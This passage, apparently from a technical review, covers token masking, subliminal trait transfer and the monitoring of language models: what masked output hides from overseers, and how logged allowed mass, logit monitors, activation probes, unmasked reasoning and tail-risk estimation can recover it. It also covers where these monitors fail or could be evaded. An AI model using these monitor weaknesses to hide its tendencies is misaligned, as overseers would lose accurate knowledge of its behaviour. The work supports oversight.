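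Fine-tuning raised the probability of the first token of the animal's name almost everywhere, even after "The capital of France is". The fine-tuned teacher had learned little more than this, so banning that token was enough to remove the tendency. A prompted teacher instead represents the animal as a concept, with a meaning, a spelling and a category, each of which can influence the output.

This is the clearest case of removal in the study, although it covers only the outlets the researchers measured. The training was also very narrow, and a trait learned from more varied examples might be harder to block. The operator also has to know what to ban. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found no way to block a trait carried by a single token without knowing what the trait was. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes the same limitation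 in existing methods that mask particular tokens in the training data.

### What a student still learns

A ban may matter even if the teacher's output still contains traces of the trait, because a student may not pick them up. Kim and Choi trained students on number lists generated by Qwen teachers that favored either ravens or snails. They measured transfer as the difference between the two groups of students in the log odds of "raven" against "snail". Without any intervention, the difference was statistically clear but tiny, at 0.017 in natural logarithms, which means the odds of "raven" were about 1.7% higher for students of the raven teacher.

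They tried banning specific digits in specific places. They also tried patching, which replaces the output of selected attention heads with what those heads produce under a neutral prompt. Attention heads carry information from earlier in the text. Kim and Choi had identified 16 "relay" heads that pass on the trait and eight "identity" heads that distinguish one trait from another. Four heads belong to both groups.

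| Intervention while the teacher wrote | Transfer remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Ban on 4 features | 64% |
| Ban on 14 features | 26% |
| Patch of the 16 relay heads | 58% |
| Patch of all 20 relay and identity heads | 51% |
| Patch of 20 random heads | 104% |

Kim and Choi argue that bans on surface features cannot stop a prompted trait and that a defense should target the internal circuit. Their student results only partly support this. The wider ban cut transfer to about a quarter and the best patch cut it to about half, but neither eliminated it. The margins of error overlap, so the ban may not be better than the patch, but nothing here suggests that it is worse.

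As a side effect, the ban moved both groups of students further from the original model in ways unrelated to the choice between ravens and snails. The researchers also built the ban list from the preference chains of two known traits, and an operator who didn't know the trait could not do the same.

The visible traces did not reliably predict what students learned. Under the wider ban, most of the transfer disappeared, but the difference between the two teachers' character frequencies remained at 81% of its original size. In another test, Kim and Choi selected answers so that both teachers had the same average first digit, and detected no reduction in transfer. When they fixed every number in advance and let only features such as spacing and list length vary, students of the raven teacher leaned towards snails instead.

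Most of the transfer depended on the 12% of tokens where the two teachers differed most. Leaving those tokens out of training reduced transfer to 14% of its original level. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier research that traced transfer to similar positions. But a developer needs the probabilities from both teachers, not just the text, to find these tokens.

Rewriting ordinary sentences does not reliably remove a trait either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models acquired a teacher model's preference from faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, even after strict filtering for content. Only two of the five traits transferred strongly, and the only model tested was GPT-4.1 nano.

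### Acting inside the model or through the prompt

Patching had a larger effect on the teacher's visible output than on its students. With the relay heads patched, all four of the long number chains Kim and Choi tested stopped at once. When they also banned every digit, the raven teacher's name leak fell from 9.2% to 1.3%, but a teacher with the trait "ice" still leaked its word 74.8% of the time, down from 94.6%. However, a chain stops as soon as no single feature exceeds the threshold, and the patch left 95–96% of the internal difference between traits in place.

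Intervening inside a model can also be less precise than masking. In the Taboo experiments, steering produced far more rule violations than either mask. In the human test, 44.8% of the steered descriptions switched out of Italian, compared with 6.3% of the masked ones. The steering may have weakened the forbidden words but not the ideas behind them, while disrupting the choice of language.

Asking the model to avoid a subject works differently again, because the request puts the subject into the prompt. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B requests such as "Describe an arctic environment", followed by instructions such as "Do not mention white bear". The model never used the forbidden terms. But a simple classifier trained to detect the concept in the model's internal activity gave the concept an average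 score of 0.79, compared with 0.16 when the prompt did not mention it and 0.76 when the prompt asked the model to include it.

These scores come from the model's first layer and are averaged over the whole text, so the classifier may partly have been recognizing words in the instruction. Scores also rose when the instruction described the concept without naming it, but a description still refers to the concept. Answers given under the instruction were only slightly closer in meaning to the concept than answers to prompts that left it out, by 0.012 on the study's similarity scale. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often turned to crisis management and safety planning.

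Ramnauth and Scassellati do not establish whether this internal trace influences the answer or only accompanies compliance with the instruction. Either way, their result does not carry over directly to masking, because an unannounced mask adds nothing to the prompt and so cannot prime the model with a subject as an instruction can. An operator who also lists the banned words in the prompt could get the effects of both the mask and the instruction.

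## What masked output can and cannot tell a monitor

Suppose an AI agent is tidying a folder of customer records, and a guardrail forbids the token "delete". When the agent decides what to do with a record, it can output only "archive" or "keep", and the text ends there. The table compares two models that could run the agent.

| Next token | Model A, no mask | Model B, no mask | Either model with the mask |
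|---|---|---|---|
| delete | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 |
| archive | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 |
| keep | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 |

Without the mask, Model A would almost always delete the record and Model B almost never would, but with it, both models archive the record half the time and keep it the other half. A monitor that saw only masked output could not tell the two models apart, no matter how much it read. A single unmasked output would be strong evidence of which model produced it, because "delete" is 999 times as likely from Model A as from Model B.

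Sampling exactly from *g* does not help, because rejection sampling would also return "archive" and "keep" equally often for both models. Masking already matches *g* here, since every allowed token is certain to end in a permitted text, which satisfies Alpay and Senturk's condition. The two models have the same *g* and differ only in *Z*, which is 0.001 for Model A and 0.999 for Model B.

The same split applies to any model and any rule. If *b* stands for the distribution of texts that break the rule, then

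p = Z × g + (1 − Z) × b.

Samples from *g* show how the model behaves when it follows the rule. They give no information about how often it would have broken the rule, which depends on *Z*, or what it would have written in those cases, which is described by *b*.

On longer texts, exact sampling can hide more than plain masking does. In the soup example, 60% of replies start by boiling the soup, both with plain masking and with no mask, so a reader of the masked replies can still see that the model's replies usually start with the opening that usually leads to "pot". With exact sampling from *g*, only 14% of replies start that way.

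### What each method leaves to record

With plain masking, the program can record the allowed mass at each step by adding up the probabilities of the allowed tokens before rescaling them, which takes very little computation. For the agent's choice, it would record 0.001 for Model A and 0.999 for Model B, although the outputs look the same.

For longer texts, a monitor can estimate *Z* by multiplying the allowed masses within each masked text and averaging the products over many texts. This also works on live traffic, where each prompt may appear only once, because each product is an unbiased estimate of *Z* for its own prompt. The average over all requests then estimates the average *Z* over all prompts.

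To estimate *Z*, the overseer has to average the products, not their logarithms. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* describes a sum of log(1/α), which averages 2.05 bits in the soup example. That converts to a probability of 0.24, while *Z* is 0.42. The program also has to sample its tokens. If it always takes the most likely allowed token, the log covers only one path, and the product for the soup is 0.1 every time.

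A log of allowed mass is most useful when a small risk is present in nearly every reply. If a model always gives a banned token a probability of one in 10,000 at a particular point, one masked reply is enough to measure that probability, while an overseer counting unmasked replies would need about 10,000 to see the token once. The log has no such advantage when the risk arises only after a rare opening. If one reply in 10,000 starts in a way that nearly always leads to the banned token, the masked model also has to produce that opening before the risk appears in the log.

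Importance sampling uses the same products as weights, so it gives the same estimate if the program stores the weights before rescaling them to sum to one. With ten drafts, every weight is 0.001 for Model A and 0.999 for Model B before rescaling, but 0.1 for both afterward.

In sequential Monte Carlo, the average final weight again estimates *Z*. If the program also applies a pass-or-fail check, such as running the code, the estimate covers the rule and the check together. An overseer who wants to know only how often the model would break the rule has to store the weight factors for the rule and the check separately.

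Learned lookahead can make the log misleading because it steers the model away from risky openings, so the mask less often has much to remove. A program that sampled the soup sentences exactly from *g* would record an average allowed mass of 0.79 at the last word, which could be misread as the model obeying the rule 79% of the time. The importance weights avoid this error, since every text has a weight of 0.42 under exact sampling from *g*.

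Rejection sampling leaves the fullest record, because every discarded draft is a sample of what the model writes without constraints. But the share of all drafts that pass can understate the average *Z* across prompts, because prompts that often lead to violations take more attempts. Suppose one prompt never leads to a violation and another does 99% of the time. Getting one permitted reply to each takes 101 attempts on average, so about 2% of drafts pass, although the average *Z* is about 50%. The share of requests whose first draft passes estimates that average correctly, even when the program prunes failed beginnings, because pruning affects only later drafts.

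### Stopping and flagging

If a guardrail stops the reply at a forbidden token, an overseer can count the stops. It would stop Model A 999 times in 1,000 and Model B once. The text before the stop comes from the unmasked model, so the overseer also sees what led up to the violation. However, Model A's users would almost never get a finished answer.

Flagging lets the model continue and marks the reply for review. The overseer can then read the violation and what follows it, which may show whether the disallowed word was part of anything harmful. But flagging alone doesn't stop the model from acting. If an agent issued a command to delete a record, the record would be gone before the review unless the program held the command until someone had checked it.

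The backtracking ban that Candussio and colleagues tested falls between masking and stopping. The program can count its backtracks to measure how often the model wrote a forbidden word, and the user still gets a complete reply.

Besides stopping harmless passages over one sensitive word, a classifier can miss harmful intent that harmless words conceal. Wang and colleagues try to reduce the false alarms with a second check. When the classifier marks a token as unsafe, another part of the system predicts roughly how the reply will continue, reasons about the whole context and gives its own verdict. The guardrail blocks the reply only if both checks find it unsafe. With GPT-4o as the protected model, the share of sensitive but harmless requests that the guardrail wrongly blocked was 7.2%, compared with 28.4% for a standard stream guardrail of the same size. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded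 also fell, from 17.2% to 12.5%. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training.)

An overseer who receives only the final text from a masked model cannot tell whether the mask had any effect. But anyone with the model, the exact tokens and the masking rule can run the text through the model again and recompute the total probability it gave to allowed tokens at each step, because that probability depends only on the preceding text. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) replayed stored conversations this way to train monitors, which performed almost as well as monitors trained on the model's original internal state. An outside auditor who can reach a model only through a company's API usually can't rerun the text.

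| Method | What the program can record | Does it show how often the model would break the rule? | Does any forbidden text survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain masking | Allowed mass at each step | Yes, from the average product over many sampled texts | No |
| Importance sampling | Weights before rescaling | Yes, from their average | No |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Average weight, carried through each resampling | Yes, for the rule and any checks combined | No |
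| Rejection sampling | Discarded drafts and the outcome of each first draft | Yes, from the share of first drafts that pass | Yes, in full |
| Stopping | The text up to the stop | Yes, as far as the classifier is accurate | The beginning |
| Flagging | The whole reply and the flag | Yes, as far as the classifier is accurate | Yes, in full |

### Masked mass as a warning signal

The masked mass is the exact probability the model gave to the disallowed tokens, which can be high for reasons unrelated to the model's intentions. The program can easily log this number, but an operator who raises an alarm whenever it is high may get false alarms.

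Masked mass can rise even as answers become more readable. In Lee's test of the chat format, small models began to repeat a label before their answer. For the 4-billion-parameter model in English, the format raised the median masked mass from 0.27 to 0.99, while the share of unreadable answers fell from 9.2% to 0.5%. An alarm based on masked mass would have gone off on nearly every request, even though more of the answers were readable.

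Format masks cause the same kind of false alarm. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* points out that many positions in a structured reply have only one valid token. The allowed mass at such a position is the model's probability for that bracket or field name, and it may be low only because the model would have put a space first. An operator who enforces both a schema and a word ban should therefore log the two separately.

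When a word is banned, the masked mass (the probability the model gives to disallowed tokens) does not show how the model would have used the word. A model gives "overdose" a high probability whether it is explaining how to prevent one or encouraging one. The masked mass also misses harmful text that uses only permitted words. It can stay near zero throughout such a reply, even one that describes a dangerous procedure.

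The masked mass also depends on the text generated so far. In the soup example, the masked mass before the last word is 0.9 after one opening and 0.1 after the other, and a single reply shows only one of these values. The mask can also change the text in a way that inflates later values. Suppose an operator bans a brand name that a model would normally use once and then replace with "it". With the ban, the name never appears, so the model may still give it a probability of 0.9 in each of five sentences. The masked masses then add up to 4.5, which suggests four or five mentions, although the unmasked model would have made only one.

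These problems make it hard to set a threshold. Lee's value of about 0.48 for tool menus was exploratory, and there is no evidence that it would suit a word ban. It is probably safer to compare a prompt's masked mass with the usual value for the same model, format and rule than to use one cutoff for everything.

An overseer may also have only part of the data, because many systems store the probabilities of just the few most likely tokens. If the stored allowed tokens add up to 0.30 and the stored forbidden ones to 0.65, the remaining 0.05 could belong to either group, so the masked mass lies between 0.65 and 0.70. This range is narrow enough to identify Model A. In Lee's data, the stored tokens covered 98.2% of the probability on average.

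The log leaves out too much of the probability to measure rare tendencies. If no forbidden token is on the list, forbidden tokens could have anywhere from zero to 1.8% of the probability, so a monitor cannot tell a one in 1,000 chance from one in a billion. This uncertainty compounds over a text. If 1.8% were missing at each of 200 steps, the product of the allowed masses could be anywhere from 0.03 to 1, even if no forbidden token ever appeared on the list. The program also has to store the probabilities from before the mask, because those from after it are identical for Models A and B.

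### Monitoring other token probabilities

A monitor can also look at tokens that are not banned. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares the average logit of words that typically begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", with that of words that typically begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure". The difference shows at each step whether the model is closer to refusing or to complying, even if neither kind of word appears in the reply.

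The tests covered four open-weight models and three kinds of jailbreak, with 60 harmful requests for each combination. A score based on the first five tokens gave a fair indication of whether an attack would succeed. It was higher for a successful attack than for a failed one 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A rule that stopped replies based on those five tokens cut the share of successful attacks from 39.6% to 13.1%.

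The rule never stopped a harmless request in ordinary wording, but it stopped 46% of those that Park and colleagues had put into the same unusual formats as the attacks. It was therefore responding partly to the format.

Word lists also transfer poorly between situations. When Park and colleagues counted their chosen words in finished replies, the counts detected one kind of jailbreak no better than chance, because those replies often avoided the standard phrases. Lists learned from actual replies worked very well on the kind of attack they came from, but much less well on others. A list of banned words probably has the same weakness, since an operator writes it with particular cases in mind.

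The method needs the logits of specific words, which an API may not provide. When Park and colleagues kept only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, just 2–3% of the refusal words remained, and the resulting score had almost no relation to the full score. They therefore recommend the method for auditing open-weight models, but not as a general monitor for deployed models.

Oldfield and colleagues found that token probabilities can reveal an influence that the answer does not show. They asked four models, with 12 to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong, and added a hint about which answer the user preferred. They tested the monitor only on cases where the model gave the hinted answer, and its task was to detect whether the hint had changed that answer. The gap between the logits of the two possible answers was a strong predictor, scoring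 0.92 to 0.96 on the same kind of ranking test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Masking can leave this sort of evidence intact if the program stores the logits before changing them. But these answers were single tokens produced without reasoning, so the result may not carry over to long replies.

### Monitoring internal activations

A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes to produce the logits. A probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. Since the model has already computed the activations, running a probe takes far less compute than running a second language model on the text.

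As Kim and Choi note, banning a token does not change the model's activations at a given prefix. In the agent example, both models' activations must contain whatever makes "delete" likely or unlikely, since the logits are computed from them. A probe can also learn from examples of harmful content, so it does not depend on a list of words.

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse of the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes training such probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as a language model reading the same requests and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Accuracy appeared to improve further when the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to a language model, although the margins of error were wide.

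These probes read only the user's request, so masking the reply does not affect them. Their main weakness is input that differs from their training data. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the researchers changed the design. The methods also did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to the reply in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe reads the activations of Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model, at every token. They trained it on more than a million labeled passages from the work of AI agents, each a single request, action or explanation. Because each passage has its own label, the probe learns to distinguish a harmful request from the harmless refusal that follows it.

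The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, detected 72.7%. The researchers had set both to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate dataset. In one case, a user described destroying a company's billing data as routine cleanup. The probe flagged the request, the model's reasoning and the command, while Kimi K3 flagged none of them. The comparison favors the probe somewhat, since it had specialized training and Kimi K3 had only a prompt. On short, isolated requests, language models did better when the limit on false alarms was strict.

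The probe reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6% when it ran on an extra graphics processor and by up to 8% when it shared the existing ones. In a replay of recorded attacks, the share that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attackers had not known about the probe, and at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behavior. Alfano and colleagues did not test whether a model could deliberately evade the probe.

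*Undercurrent* (2026), an open-source library for running probes on live models, separates probes that can stop a reply from those that can only flag it. An inline probe can end the reply, so the system has to wait for its result, and the developer chooses what happens if the result comes too late. An asynchronous probe only observes, so it cannot delay or stop the reply.

None of these studies tested a probe on masked output. A mask can lead the model to write text that it would rarely write otherwise, and the probe's training data may not have included anything similar. Kramár and colleagues had trouble with unfamiliar input, so a developer who combines a mask with a probe should test them together.

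Activations may also add less than they seem to. In the test with hints, Oldfield and colleagues compared monitors that read the model's original activations with monitors that read those from a slightly altered replay of the same conversation. Monitors using the original activations scored 0.96 to 0.98, and those using the best altered replay scored at most 0.014 lower, so most of the information was available from the transcript, given the model and enough training examples. With a mask, however, the transcript contains the substitute instead of the model's own choice. Replaying Model A's "archive" would still reveal the high probability of "delete" just before it, but a monitor that reads only the words could not detect this.

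### Leaving the written reasoning unmasked

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it for signs of trouble. Alfano and colleagues cite evidence that this can expose misconduct that is harder to detect from actions and answers alone. But the reasoning may not reflect what determines the answer, and it can become less informative if developers train the model against a monitor that reads it.

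A word ban that covers a model's reasoning removes some of the words a monitor would look for. If "delete" is banned, a model that would have reasoned that it should delete the records might instead write that it should clear them out, or end up planning something else. The mask does not retrain the model, so its effect ends when the operator lifts it, but until then the ban partly determines the text the monitor reads.

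The operator can instead apply the mask only once the final answer begins. The reasoning is then an ordinary sample from the unmasked model, and any conflict between it and the answer is visible. If Model A decides at the end of its reasoning to delete the record but answers "archive", the overseer can see that the mask changed the outcome. The operator may have to keep the reasoning from users, since it can contain the banned material.

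A monitor that can read a model's reasoning may still misjudge whether the final answer will be safe. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested ways to predict this from the reasoning. A simple probe on the activations did significantly better than people, language models or text classifiers that read the words, and it did well even before the reasoning was complete. The written reasoning sometimes misled its readers. Probing the activations therefore complements leaving the reasoning unmasked, and an operator can do both while still masking the answer.

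### Measuring rare harmful outputs

A monitor can use the average product of allowed masses to estimate how often a model would break a rule about tokens, because the program can check the rule at every step. But often nobody can judge whether a reply is harmful until it is finished, so a monitor can measure the rate of harmful replies only from a sample that includes some.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) state in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that sampling from a substitute model can show how often the original produces something only if the substitute can produce every text that the original can. A masked model fails this condition for any harmful reply that contains a banned token. Such a reply never appears in the sample, so reweighting the sample cannot account for it. The estimate would cover only harmful replies made up entirely of permitted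 tokens.

Sampling from the unmasked model meets the condition but can take a very long time. If an event is much rarer than one in *n*, then *n* samples will almost always miss it, and the estimate will be zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton (2024) posed an early version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They studied how often a random prompt would lead to a particular output in small models that always take the most likely token. Two methods beat plain sampling: importance sampling, which searches for prompts that produce the output and then corrects for the search, and extrapolation from the model's activations on ordinary prompts. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it needs to find examples of the output, which may be impossible for the rarest events.

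Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on replies to a single request. They shift a copy of the model towards harmful replies, sample from the copy, and use a separate judge model to identify the harmful samples. They weight each harmful sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Blending the copy with the original helps ensure that the copy can produce everything the original can.

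Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 samples and the copy does so half the time. There is a 95% chance that 500 samples from the original contain no harmful reply. About 250 of 500 samples from the copy would be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0002. Adding up these weights and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. This is the reverse of masking, because sampling from the copy makes the unwanted output common enough for the overseer to measure.

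The researchers compared these estimates with the results of sampling each original model 10,000 times per request. The two generally agreed, although the new method used only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The comparison is least certain for the rarest replies, because 10,000 samples are too few to measure them well. If 10 of the 10,000 are harmful, the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 18 in 10,000.

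Angell and colleagues also showed that a single answer can be misleading. They gave five models 313 harmful requests in plain wording, without jailbreaks. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One answer, always taking the likeliest token | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
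| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would label at least one reply harmful for 63% of requests, even if every reply were safe. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

The rate also depends heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests in 25 ways without trying to get around any safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19%. A rate measured on one prompt is therefore a poor guide to deployment, and the same caution applies to *Z*. They had more success using estimates from 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%.

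The method requires access to the model's weights and was tested only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering. It also misses anything the judge misses.

### Whether a guardrail has to measure anything

An operator could reply that a guardrail needs to prevent banned output and doesn't also need to measure the model's tendencies. If the banned token never appears, the mask has worked, and Models A and B are equally safe with it. The operator can study those tendencies before release, with the mask off.

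This is a good defense of masking only if the mask works and someone does the separate study. A mask can fail if a developer forgets to apply it to a new feature, or if the model produces a spelling that the list leaves out. Suppose the agent handles a million records and the mask is missing for one in 1,000 of them. Model A would delete about 999 records and Model B about one. The more an operator relies on the mask, the more *Z* matters, because it determines how much damage a gap would cause.

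Tests before release also use prompts chosen in advance. As the rephrased requests showed, small changes in wording can change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so a model that seemed safe in testing may rely heavily on its mask in use. For rules about tokens, logging the allowed mass would show that reliance without removing the mask.

An operator can measure a mask's effect by running the same prompts with and without it. Suppose a judge finds 200 harmful replies among 1,000 unmasked ones, and 180 of the 200 contain a banned word. With the mask, no reply contains a banned word, but the judge still finds 150 harmful ones. Counting banned words would suggest that the mask had removed 90% of the harmful replies, when it had removed only a quarter. The unmasked replies also show how the model would have used the banned words, so the operator can check whether the list catches dangerous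 content or mostly blocks harmless mentions.

An operator can repeat this comparison after release by privately rerunning a small share of real requests without the mask, where the users' privacy terms allow it. One percent of a million daily requests gives 10,000 unmasked replies. If none breaks the rule, the true rate of violations is probably below three in 10,000. An agent's unmasked run needs a simulated environment, because Model A would otherwise delete real records during the test.
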